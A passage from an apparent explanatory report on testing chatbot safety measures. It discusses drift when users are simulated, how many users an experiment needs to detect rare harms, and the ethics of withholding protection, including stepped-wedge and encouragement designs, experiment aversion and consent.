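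The proposed remedy is to describe each person in more detail. After a first round, the researchers ask the simulated user about further traits, pool the answers from the two conditions, pick one at random, and add it to the description used in both. They repeat this with a few traits at a time until the control answers are similar enough.

In the survey setting, drift eventually declined, but adding region, income, education and marital status at first increased it for several models. Adding religion and questions closely related to immigration reduced it. In the book and film settings, adding detail reduced drift for some models but had almost no effect on others, mainly GPT-OSS-20B. Longer descriptions can also narrow the range of people the model imitates, so the result may apply to fewer real users.

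The estimated treatment effects changed over the first few rounds and then stabilised, but Lin and colleagues point out that a stable estimate can still be biased. Their experiments included no real people, so they cannot show whether the corrected effects were closer to human reactions. A developer could check this by running one small randomised test with real users and simulating the same test. Comparing the results would measure the simulation's bias, just as comparing a log with a randomised test measures the log's bias. The simulator that Jin and Syrgkanis use imitates only the chatbot, so it avoids the problem of simulating human reactions.

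### How large the experiment must be

How many users an experiment needs depends mostly on how rare the harm is. If the harm rate is p₀ without the measure and p₁ with it, the number of users needed in each group is

$$n=7.85\times\frac{p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)}{(p_0-p_1)^2}$$

With this many users, a standard test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

| Harm rates | Users per group | Expected cases of harm in the two groups |
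|---|---|---|
| 3% and 2% | about 3,800 | 115 and 76 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | about 470,000 | 47 and 24 |
| 0.005% and 0.004% | about 7.1 million | 350 and 280 |

For a measure that halves a rare harm, n, the number of users needed in each group, is about 47 divided by the original rate, so the experiment has to run until about 47 people in the unprotected group have been harmed. A developer could reduce n by testing only high-risk users. If their original rate were 0.1%, about 47,000 people per group would be enough, although the result might not apply to other users. An experiment that randomises conversations instead of users will need more than n conversations per group if a few people account for many of them.

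### The objection to withholding protection

The second row of the table also shows an ethical problem, because if the measure works as hoped, about 24 people in the group without it will come to harm that it would have prevented. When the harm is a suicide attempt, a developer cannot disregard this for the sake of better statistics.

But releasing an untested measure has risks too. In a service with 100 million users and a harm rate of 0.01%, a measure that raised the rate by half would harm another 5,000 people, and the log might not reveal the increase. An experiment is therefore justified only if there is real doubt about whether the measure does more good than harm. If strong evidence already shows that it protects people, withholding it is very hard to justify.

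One option is to release the measure to everyone, but in a random order. *The stepped wedge trial design* describes the medical version, in which groups start treatment at different, randomly chosen times until all of them have it. A company that already releases updates in stages could randomise the order without increasing the average wait.

Prost, Binik and colleagues (2015), in *Logistic, ethical, and political dimensions of stepped wedge trials*, studied six such evaluations and interviewed the people who ran them. They conclude that the best arguments for the design are logistical and political rather than ethical, because withholding a treatment people need is a problem even for a short time. Researchers must still be genuinely uncertain about the treatment, though the uncertainty may be about how large its effect is or whether it works in ordinary conditions. Prost and colleagues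 also warn that a policy change halfway through can disrupt a staggered trial more than an ordinary one. A new chatbot model released mid-trial could have the same effect. Once everyone has the safety measure, there is no comparison group left, so the design suits harms that appear quickly.

The developer could instead leave the filter available to everyone and send a random half of users a message encouraging them to turn it on. No one loses access, but the experiment needs many more users. Suppose the message raises the share of users with the filter on from 10% to 30%, and the people it persuades have typical risk. Detecting a fall in their risk from 3% to 2% would take about 107,000 users per group instead of 3,800, and detecting a fall from 0.01% to 0.005% would take about 14 million. The message must also affect risk only by changing who uses the filter. If it warns people about dangerous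 replies, it may make them more careful even if they leave the filter off.

A randomised test can also avoid leaving anyone unprotected by comparing two plausible measures, though many people seem to dislike even this kind of experiment. *Are randomised controlled trials ethical?* quotes 2019 research by Meyer and colleagues, covering 16 studies and 5,873 participants. Participants often approved of giving everyone either of two untested policies but disapproved of a randomised test to find out which was better. Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, dispute this. They found that people dislike an experiment no more than they dislike its worst condition, and that correcting a statistical problem removed the extra dislike of experiments in the seven scenarios they tested. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust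 empirical phenomenon*, reply to later critics that the critics' own direct replication reproduced the effect.

When neither of two policies is known to be better, it is hard to defend giving everyone one of them untested rather than comparing the two, even if most people feel otherwise. Consent is a more serious concern. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* points out that users of social media platforms are rarely even aware of such tests. The usual excuse is that the risk is minimal, which may be true of two wordings for a button but not of two ways to answer someone who is thinking about suicide. A developer comparing such answers should have outside ethical review and a rule for stopping early if one group does worse.

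Comparing two measures also shows only how they differ, not whether either is better than no measure. If both drive people to more dangerous sources, they may look equally good in the comparison. The difference between them will often be small, and telling a rate of 0.005% from one of 0.004% takes about 7.1 million users per group (last row of the table).
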